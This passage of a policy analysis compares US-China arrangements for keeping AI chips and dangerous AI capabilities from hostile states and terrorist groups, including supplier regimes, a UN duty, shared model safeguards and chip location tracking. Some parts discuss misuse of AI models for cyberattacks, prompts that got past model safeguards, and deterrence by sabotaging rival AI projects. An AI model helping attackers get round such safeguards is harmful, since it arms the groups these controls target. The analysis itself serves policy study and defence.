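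Beijing could quietly refuse the sale under its own law without joining the regime, and so remain free to criticise it. But a quiet refusal is hard to see, so American officials might not know whether China had refused a buyer or the buyer had never asked.

### Chinese chips abroad

Public evidence on China's exports of AI chips is thin, and most of it dates from 2025. In June 2025, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year and would deliver most or all of them inside China. In July, Bloomberg reported that Huawei had offered an older model, in quantities in the low thousands, to possible buyers in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Thailand, but had not completed any of those deals.

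In May 2025, for example, a Malaysian deputy minister announced a project that would use 3,000 Huawei AI chips. The government distanced itself from the announcement almost at once, after it attracted attention in Washington. Malaysia had reason to want the chips, but it had a stronger reason to avoid offending the United States.

Nothing in this evidence suggests large exports so far. Chinese companies also want more chips than their domestic suppliers can make, which leaves few to sell abroad. Bessent said in November 2026 that China was placing few orders for Nvidia's H200 while it tried to build its own industry. He added that China was probably many years behind (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The few orders could mean that Chinese chips are good enough for many buyers or that Beijing is forcing companies to use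 them.

The chips are already powerful enough to matter. Huawei's Ascend 910C reportedly does about 800 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of

800 × 16 = 12,800.

That is more than two and a half times the main American threshold and about four-fifths of an H100's score. A regime that adopted that threshold but left out Huawei would have a large gap once Huawei had chips to spare.

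Washington would probably have to change its position on Huawei's Ascend chips before Beijing would join a supplier regime. In May 2025 BIS warned companies that using the chips could break American export rules, because Huawei had probably had them made with American technology and without permission. Under a supplier regime, Beijing would license exports of those same chips to approved buyers. Unless BIS withdrew its warning, a customer in Brazil could follow the regime's rules and still risk an American penalty. China would be unlikely to take on a supplier's duties while Washington disputed its right to sell the chips.

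This problem will probably grow with China's industry. If Huawei becomes a large exporter, the other members will need China more, and Chinese companies will depend less on American chips in third states. But China will then have more sales to lose and a stronger bargaining position. Washington might get better terms if it made an offer while Chinese exports are still small, though it would then be hard to persuade Congress that China's membership was worth a concession.

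### Would it join?

A Chinese official who favoured joining could argue that China has joined a supplier regime under US restrictions before. It entered the NSG while under an American arms embargo and stayed when Washington tightened nuclear controls. Membership didn't stop it from selling reactors to Pakistan or criticising other supplier regimes at the UN. Chinese law also already covers terrorist end uses. The official could add that if governments are going to write rules for AI chips anyway, China would do better to have a veto over them than to wait for BIS to announce them.

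Beijing's conduct in November gives this argument some support. Beijing threatened countermeasures over the chip rule, but Xi still met Trump and China extended the mineral suspension. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University told Bloomberg, in the article carried by The Straits Times, that Beijing was keeping the AI dispute from affecting the trade truce. If Beijing can keep chips separate from minerals, it might also join controls aimed at terrorists while still objecting to US controls on China.

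The comparison is imperfect because the truce gives China benefits such as lower tariffs. China extended the suspension for only two months and took on no new obligations. Zhao also said Beijing keeps a "re-escalation switch" in case Washington's next move on chips goes further.

China has often been less willing to keep cooperation separate from unrelated disputes. In August 2022, Beijing suspended cooperation with the United States on drugs and international crime after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. Xi now says the two countries are making progress in both areas. In July 2024, Beijing suspended talks on arms control and non-proliferation over American arms sales to Taiwan.

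An official opposed to joining could argue that AI chips are the very goods Washington is trying to deny China, and that the regime would gather information about where Chinese companies obtain them. In the 1990s China made non-proliferation promises when the United States lifted sanctions or opened trade in return. The United States is offering nothing similar now. It would keep its controls on China, get Chinese help with its other targets, and might also learn more about Chinese companies.

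This is the stronger argument for now. Beijing has accepted American restrictions and a supplier regime at the same time before, but it has never helped police a trade on which its own companies depended so heavily. The theory that rivals collude against newcomers doesn't help much either, since it assumes both rivals already have what they are denying to others.

The argument would weaken if Washington offered something of value, such as a dependable supply of H200-class chips or a binding limit on its own use of the regime's records. American officials say they won't negotiate over export controls, but in 2025 they suspended the Affiliates Rule in exchange for rare earths. A concession on AI chips would be much larger. Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security, quoted in the Los Angeles Times, calls the restrictions "the key obstacle to China's AI progress", which is why Beijing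 would want the concession and Washington would be reluctant to make it.

### What to look for

China could show some willingness to join without signing anything. The clearest sign would be a Chinese licence requirement for AI chip exports, with a published policy of refusing designated terrorists and at least one hostile state. A licence requirement alone would be weaker evidence, since Beijing might want to keep scarce chips at home or use them to put pressure on other countries, as it has with minerals.

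Enforcement would be stronger evidence of China's willingness to cooperate than a published rule. If China prosecuted a trader for sending AI chips to North Korea, or used the incident channel to warn Washington about a criminal group, it would be giving something up for the shared aim. The best test would be Beijing's response to another American chip rule. If it retaliated through trade but continued the AI dialogue, that would suggest it can separate the two, but if it suspended the dialogue, it would be returning to its conduct of 2022 and 2024.

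Large sales of Huawei chips to Iran or Russia would be strong evidence that Beijing would not join. So would a demand that Washington lift its controls before Beijing would discuss even terrorists' access to AI. Some early evidence may come soon, because Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in December, the trade truce expires on 10 January, and the mineral suspension ends on 27 January.

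## Which arrangements could separate the two aims?

No single arrangement would keep dangerous AI from both hostile states and small groups. Two partial arrangements could start soon, because neither requires Washington to drop its controls on China. Washington and Beijing could each refuse to sell to an agreed list of users, which would mainly affect states. They could also cooperate on the safeguards in AI models, which would mainly affect terrorists and criminals.

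Other candidates are a supplier regime, a United Nations obligation on all governments, and chips that report their location. The same four tests apply to all five arrangements. Would the arrangement reach the intended users? Could US controls on China stay in place? Would it give Washington new leverage over China? Could the US and Chinese governments each check that the other was complying? For the first test, suppose a North Korean weapons institute wants 5,000 H100s and an armed group wants 16, enough to run a large downloaded model.

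### Each government refuses its own sales

Under parallel national controls, Washington and Beijing would agree on a list of users, and each would deny them its own companies' chips and cloud services. Neither would inspect the other or hand over customer records.

A short list would need little new law, because the UN Security Council has already banned much of this trade with China's support. Resolution 2397 of December 2017 forbids selling North Korea anything in two customs categories, which include computers and processors. Separate UN sanctions forbid giving al-Qaeda or Islamic State economic resources of any kind, and the Council has confirmed that this includes resources used for internet hosting. Both governments should therefore already refuse the North Korean institute, and the armed group too if it is on the UN list. They could declare publicly that these bans cover AI chips and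 rented computing power, and then enforce the bans.

A longer list would be harder to agree on, because China rejects the renewed UN sanctions on Iran and no UN embargo covers Russia.

The closest precedent is the controls on chipmaking machines that the Netherlands and Japan adopted in 2023. Both governments acted under their own laws, and neither named China as the target. Kilcrease (2025), in *Choking on Export Controls?*, calls this a significant milestone because the two countries and the United States acted together in peacetime and outside the existing export control regimes. But the Netherlands and Japan never matched some American rules, such as the limits on citizens working in advanced Chinese chip factories. They were also US allies and had held long technical consultations with Washington. Washington and Beijing would start with less trust, though matching a list of names is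 easier than matching technical limits on machines.

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) warns that when countries govern AI separately, evasion tends to happen in the gaps between their rules. The armed group could buy 16 used H100s from a reseller in a country that had made no commitments. The North Korean institute would have more trouble buying 5,000 this way, but it could split the order among many resellers.

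Because no records would leave the country, China would risk little, but American officials would have little evidence beyond China's published rules and prosecutions.

### A supplier regime with exempt members

Members of a chip regime modelled on the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) would set common terms for sales to everyone else, but not to each other. The NSG exempts only nuclear-weapon states as buyers, whereas a chip regime could exempt all its members.

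US controls on China could survive only if the exemption were narrow. If it meant that the regime set no terms for sales to China, the United States could keep refusing licences under its own law, as it did with the Soviet Union. But if it gave members a right to buy from each other, the United States would have to drop those controls. China would want that right much more than the Soviet Union did, because China still needs the goods.

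The members would also need a rule for chips that Chinese companies use abroad. Suppose a Chinese company rents 10,000 H100s in Malaysia, which is not a member. If the exemption depends on where the chips are, the regime's terms apply to the data centre, and China has helped to restrict one of its own companies. If it depends on where the user is headquartered, the company is exempt, but the members must find out which data centres serve Chinese companies. Washington could use that information to enforce its own rule on rented computing power.

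Taiwan would be another difficulty. TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips there, but Beijing regards Taiwan as part of China and opposes its membership of organisations of states. Taiwan could follow the rules without joining, as some countries do with the NSG's guidelines, or it could join as a customs territory instead of a state, as it did when it entered the World Trade Organization.

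A regime would constrain the North Korean institute better than parallel controls would, but it would have little effect on the armed group. NSG members tell each other when they refuse a sale, and they are expected to consult before making a sale that another member has refused. With similar notices for chips, the institute's front companies couldn't simply go from one seller to the next. The notices would also make compliance easier to check, though a member could still hide a sale because the NSG has no inspectors of its own.

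### A duty on every government

The UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540 in April 2004, soon after investigators exposed a network run by the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan that had sold nuclear technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea. The resolution requires every government to outlaw attempts by non-state actors to acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to withhold support from actors that seek them. Governments must also guard related materials and control their export.

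An AI version of Resolution 1540 could leave US controls on China in place, because the resolution names no forbidden countries and doesn't require governments to sell to each other. It wouldn't stop the North Korean institute from buying chips for itself, since the institute acts with a state's authority, but it would forbid North Korea to pass them on to the armed group.

The existing resolution may already cover some uses of AI. Its definition of related materials includes equipment and technology on national control lists that could be used to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. AI chips are on the American list, so a lawyer could argue that governments must stop a terrorist group from renting them to design a nerve agent. The argument wouldn't work for cyberattacks, because the resolution covers only those three kinds of weapons and their means of delivery.

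To go further, governments would have to define a dangerous AI capability, which is harder than listing dangerous materials. Suppose they had to stop non-state actors from freely obtaining any model that produced more than 40 complete attacks on ExploitBench, the hacking test discussed earlier. By Anthropic's count, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 produced 50 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview produced 56, so the requirement would cover both. Anthropic could comply by limiting who uses its model, while Z.ai could do so only by not publishing GLM-5.3's parameters.

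This rule would be neutral on paper but would affect Chinese companies more, because they publish most of the strongest open-weight models. The United States could then accuse China of breaking a UN obligation whenever a Chinese company released a strong model, although China could use its Security Council veto to block UN penalties.

Zheng Lefeng, writing in the same collection as Chan, favours a UN route but would start with the United States and China. The two countries would agree on "red lines" for AI, promote them in regional and global forums, and use existing UN bodies to clarify what governments must do to prevent misuse. Zheng's model is the consensus their presidents reached in Lima in 2024 on keeping decisions to use nuclear weapons under human control. Zheng acknowledges that this agreement was largely symbolic, and it required neither country to regulate its companies.

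The committee that oversees Resolution 1540 can't do much to check compliance. It collects reports on national laws, and nearly every UN member has sent at least one, but it has no inspectors and can't punish anybody. A report may show that a country has banned sales to terrorists without showing whether its customs officers enforce the ban. The committee also connects governments that need help with their controls to those that offer it. Beijing would probably welcome a similar service for AI, since Chinese contributors to the collection ask for more help for developing countries.

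### Cooperation on models

Kyle Chan's proposals concern models instead of chips, so they avoid the dispute over US export controls. Chan wants the United States and China to coordinate on safety guidelines for models, including limits on answers about cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Without common limits, an armed group that couldn't get an answer from an American model could try a Chinese one, which Chan calls "safety arbitrage".

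The two governments would also share information about people who had tried to misuse models: what they attempted, examples of their prompts and the answers they got, and who they might be. An emergency channel would help if, for example, a group attacked one country and made the attack seem to come from the other. Chan suggests also using the channel for regular exchanges between crises.

This is the only one of the five arrangements that deals directly with how the armed group uses AI. If one company closes the group's account, a warning can reach companies in the other country before the group opens an account there. The arrangement doesn't help if the group runs a downloaded model on its own 16 chips.

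Common guidelines could partly close this gap by covering publication as well as use. A developer might have to remove a model's safety training, test what the model could then do, and keep the parameters private if the model proved too dangerous. Such a rule would be hard to negotiate, because many Chinese companies attract users abroad by publishing their models. It also wouldn't stop the North Korean institute from using models that are already public, or a state with enough chips from training its own.

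Sharing information carries more risk for both sides than sharing safety guidelines. American companies say that many of the hackers they report work for China. In November 2025 Anthropic said that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code in attacks on about 30 organisations. Beijing routinely rejects such accusations. Attackers could also use any shared prompts that had got past a model's safeguards. The governments could reduce both risks by sharing information only about groups that both consider terrorist or criminal, and by describing methods without copying the prompts.

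Safeguards are easier to check than exports. American officials can download a Chinese open-weight model and test it without asking Beijing, as they did with GLM-5.2. Chinese officials can't check American models as easily, because the leading ones are closed and OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer theirs in China. They would need an agreement that gave them access for testing. Neither government could tell what reports of misuse the other had withheld.

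Qi Haotian would begin with parallel safeguards on AI models' answers to chemical and biological questions, limited technical exchanges, and joint discussion of scenarios. None of these depends on a deal over chips, and either government could stop if the other stopped.

### Chips that report their location

A chip can show roughly where it is by answering a timed signal. A server in a known place sends a request, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and the signal has to go both ways, so

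maximum distance in kilometres = 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds.

If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip in 8 milliseconds, the chip is at most 800 kilometres away. It could be in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 kilometres away, but not in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, where a reply would take at least 26 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay the reply but can't speed up the signal, so the chip can't seem nearer than it is. The method fails if somebody extracts the chip's key and copies it to another machine. A chip disconnected from the internet doesn't reply, which gives officials a reason to send an inspector.

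CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that such a system is feasible at a significant cost. Its preferred design combines timed signals with physical inspections. The system would give investigators leads and raise smugglers' costs, but the report warns that policymakers have given too little attention to the system's shortcomings.

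The Chip Security Act would require some form of tracking for advanced chips sent abroad. Members of Congress introduced it in both chambers in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that congressional leaders cleared it in early December for inclusion in the annual defence bill. Congress had not yet passed that bill, though it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

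The committee's version, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement and lets it choose among several mechanisms, including timed signals and periodic audits. Rehman objects that an audit does little good if the owner knows when it is coming, because the owner can move anything incriminating beforehand.

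The industry has been less united than its public statements suggested. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia told him privately that it could meet them (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Around the time of the December agreement, Nvidia announced that specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips for US government audits.

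The committee's text refers to "destinations of concern", so tracking could in principle serve either aim. It would help with states such as Russia. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company in six months. If those chips had responded to timed signals, officials could have seen that they had left India.

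Tracking would do little about the armed group, because its front company could keep the 16 chips in Cyprus, where it had said they would be. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* makes a related point about larger buyers. A chip in Singapore might be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China, and its location would not show which.

### The H20 dispute

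Beijing has already treated the idea of tracking as a threat. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor safety risks" in the H20, a less powerful chip designed to comply with US export rules. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops* (Tang, 2025) reports that the regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking, as well as unnamed American AI experts who, it said, had disclosed that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. Nvidia replied that its chips have no "backdoors" that would let anyone access or control them remotely.

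The regulator published no evidence that the H20 had such a feature. The Chip Security Act was then only a bill, but the state broadcaster CGTN (2025) linked the summons to the Senate version, which it said was meant to curb Chinese access to advanced chips. That description was fair, since the chairman of the House's China committee said when the House committee approved the bill that it would help stop China from illegally acquiring American chips (Asianet Newsable, *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*).

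The dispute is good evidence that Beijing can read a neutral tool as a hostile one, but Beijing may also have had a commercial motive. Washington had allowed H20 sales to resume only about two weeks earlier, and the Chinese government wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips. The regulator's complaint also combined location reporting with remote shutdown. A chip can report its location without having a remote off switch, so a law banning such switches might answer part of the objection.

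Security concerns about chip tracking also exist outside China. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that tracking features could give attackers a new way into the systems that use the chips, including those of American allies.

Who holds the data would matter as much as the technology. CSET recommends that an outside organisation certified by BIS run the servers, but Beijing would hardly consider such an organisation independent. Under a more neutral design, China would track Huawei's exports and the United States would track Nvidia's, and each would tell the other only when a chip turned up in North Korea or another agreed place. Each government would still have to trust the other to report, and Washington would still know where Nvidia's chips were in China.

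### Tracking chips while competing with China

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes this kind of tracking as part of a plan that also assumes rivalry with China. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. The paper compares AI chips to fissile material, the uranium or plutonium needed for a nuclear bomb, and names the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) as a precedent.

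Their plan against rogue actors has three parts. Governments would track advanced chips through ownership records, inspections, cameras in data centres and location checks. They would also help protect the parameters of the most advanced models from theft. And AI companies would build in safeguards to detect and refuse dangerous requests, much as companies that make DNA to order screen orders for known pathogens.

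Hendrycks and colleagues want China to guard its own chips too. They argue that the United States would benefit if China knew where its own chips were, just as it benefits if Russia knows where its fissile material is. Powerful states can deter each other, but they can't reliably deter a terrorist group. The United States has done something similar before, when it paid to improve security at Russian nuclear sites in the 1990s. The plan could begin with parallel national controls, since China could guard its chips without letting American officials count them.

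The rest of the paper is about competition and deterrence. It calls for more chip factories in the United States and for AI-enabled weapons. It also describes mutual assured AI malfunction, a form of deterrence in which states threaten to sabotage rival projects to discourage each other from racing to dominate AI. They would do this by cyberattack or, as a last resort, by attacking data centres.

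A critical forum post, *Superintelligence Strategy a Pragmatic Path to Doom*, asks whether the United States and China are supposed to cooperate in controlling chips "that China doesn't have access to". The objection is partly right. China has many AI chips of its own and good reasons to guard them, but much less reason to help Washington track chips it can't buy.

A bigger problem is that the plan's two halves interfere with each other. A record of where China's chips are would help keep them from terrorists, but a rival could also use it to choose which data centres to sabotage. If Beijing takes the threat of sabotage seriously, it should keep that record secret. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that rivals would struggle to observe each other's progress well enough for deterrence through sabotage to work. More openness about data centres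 would make that progress easier to observe, but it would also make the data centres easier to attack.

Other critics doubt the comparison with nuclear material. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, argues that counting and capping weapons is the wrong model for AI, because AI is a general-purpose technology and the contest is over industrial inputs such as computing power, factories and talent. Chatham House adds that developers keep learning to do more with less hardware, so chip controls weaken over time. These arguments are stronger against the tracking proposals than against the rest of the plan, since screening requests and protecting models from theft don't depend on how many chips exist.

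### Relaxing controls in return for help

Washington could try to make any of these arrangements more attractive by easing some of its controls on China. It might, for example, promise to approve the export of a fixed number of H200s each quarter if Beijing required licences for AI chip exports, denied them for North Korea and shared information about terrorist groups.

The best argument for such a trade is that Beijing would get something for its help, as it did when it made non-proliferation promises in the 1990s. Washington has also begun to relax the controls without asking the Chinese government to restrict anyone else, as in the January 2026 rule on H200s.

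The concession would matter less if the controls were doing little good anyway. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (February 2026) argues for looser controls on commercial grounds, because strict ones may prove ineffective while shutting American suppliers out of the world's largest chip market. But the commentary relied on the claim that AI progress had plateaued, which is hard to defend given how rapidly models' hacking skills have improved since then.

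The arguments against the trade seem stronger now. Tang and Tran judge that H200 sales help Chinese companies train advanced models in the short term without changing China's drive to replace American technology. Washington would therefore give up some of its lead without keeping China dependent. Beijing has also held H200s at the border, so it may not value the offer highly.

More chips for China could even work against the second aim, because Chinese companies might publish the stronger models they trained. By the estimates used earlier, 100,000 H200s could do enough operations in 100 days to train about 59 models of Kimi K2.5's size, though the companies wouldn't use all the chips that way. A trade of chips for China's help against terrorists would need to include limits on publishing the most dangerous models, because otherwise it might give terrorists better tools.

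The exchange would also be lopsided, since Beijing can stop cooperating at any time but the United States can't take back chips it has delivered. Permission to rent computing power outside China would be a safer concession, because Washington could withdraw it if Beijing stopped helping. For that reason, Beijing might not want to rely more on rentals.

Congress may soon limit the concessions the president can offer. The AI Overwatch Act, which congressional leaders cleared for the same defence bill, would bar sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China for at least 18 months. It is also meant to stop Chinese AI companies from using advanced chips in data centres abroad, so it could rule out the rental concession.

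### The arrangements compared

| Arrangement | Reaches the intended users? | Can US controls on China stay? | New US leverage over China? | Can compliance be checked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel national controls | States on the agreed list; groups only if the seller recognises them | Yes | Very little | Poorly |
| Supplier regime with exempt members | States the members agree on; small groups hardly at all | Yes, if membership gives no right to buy | A lot, if members share data on Chinese users abroad | Partly, through notices of refused sales |
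| Universal duty | Groups, where governments enforce it; not states buying for themselves | Yes | Some, over open-weight models | Laws can, enforcement mostly can't |
| Cooperation on models | Groups that use online services; states hardly at all | Yes | Little, if shared information is limited | Well for safeguards, poorly for information-sharing |
| Chips that report their location | States that receive diverted chips; not groups in permitted countries | Yes | A lot, while Washington controls the data | Fairly well, with inspections |
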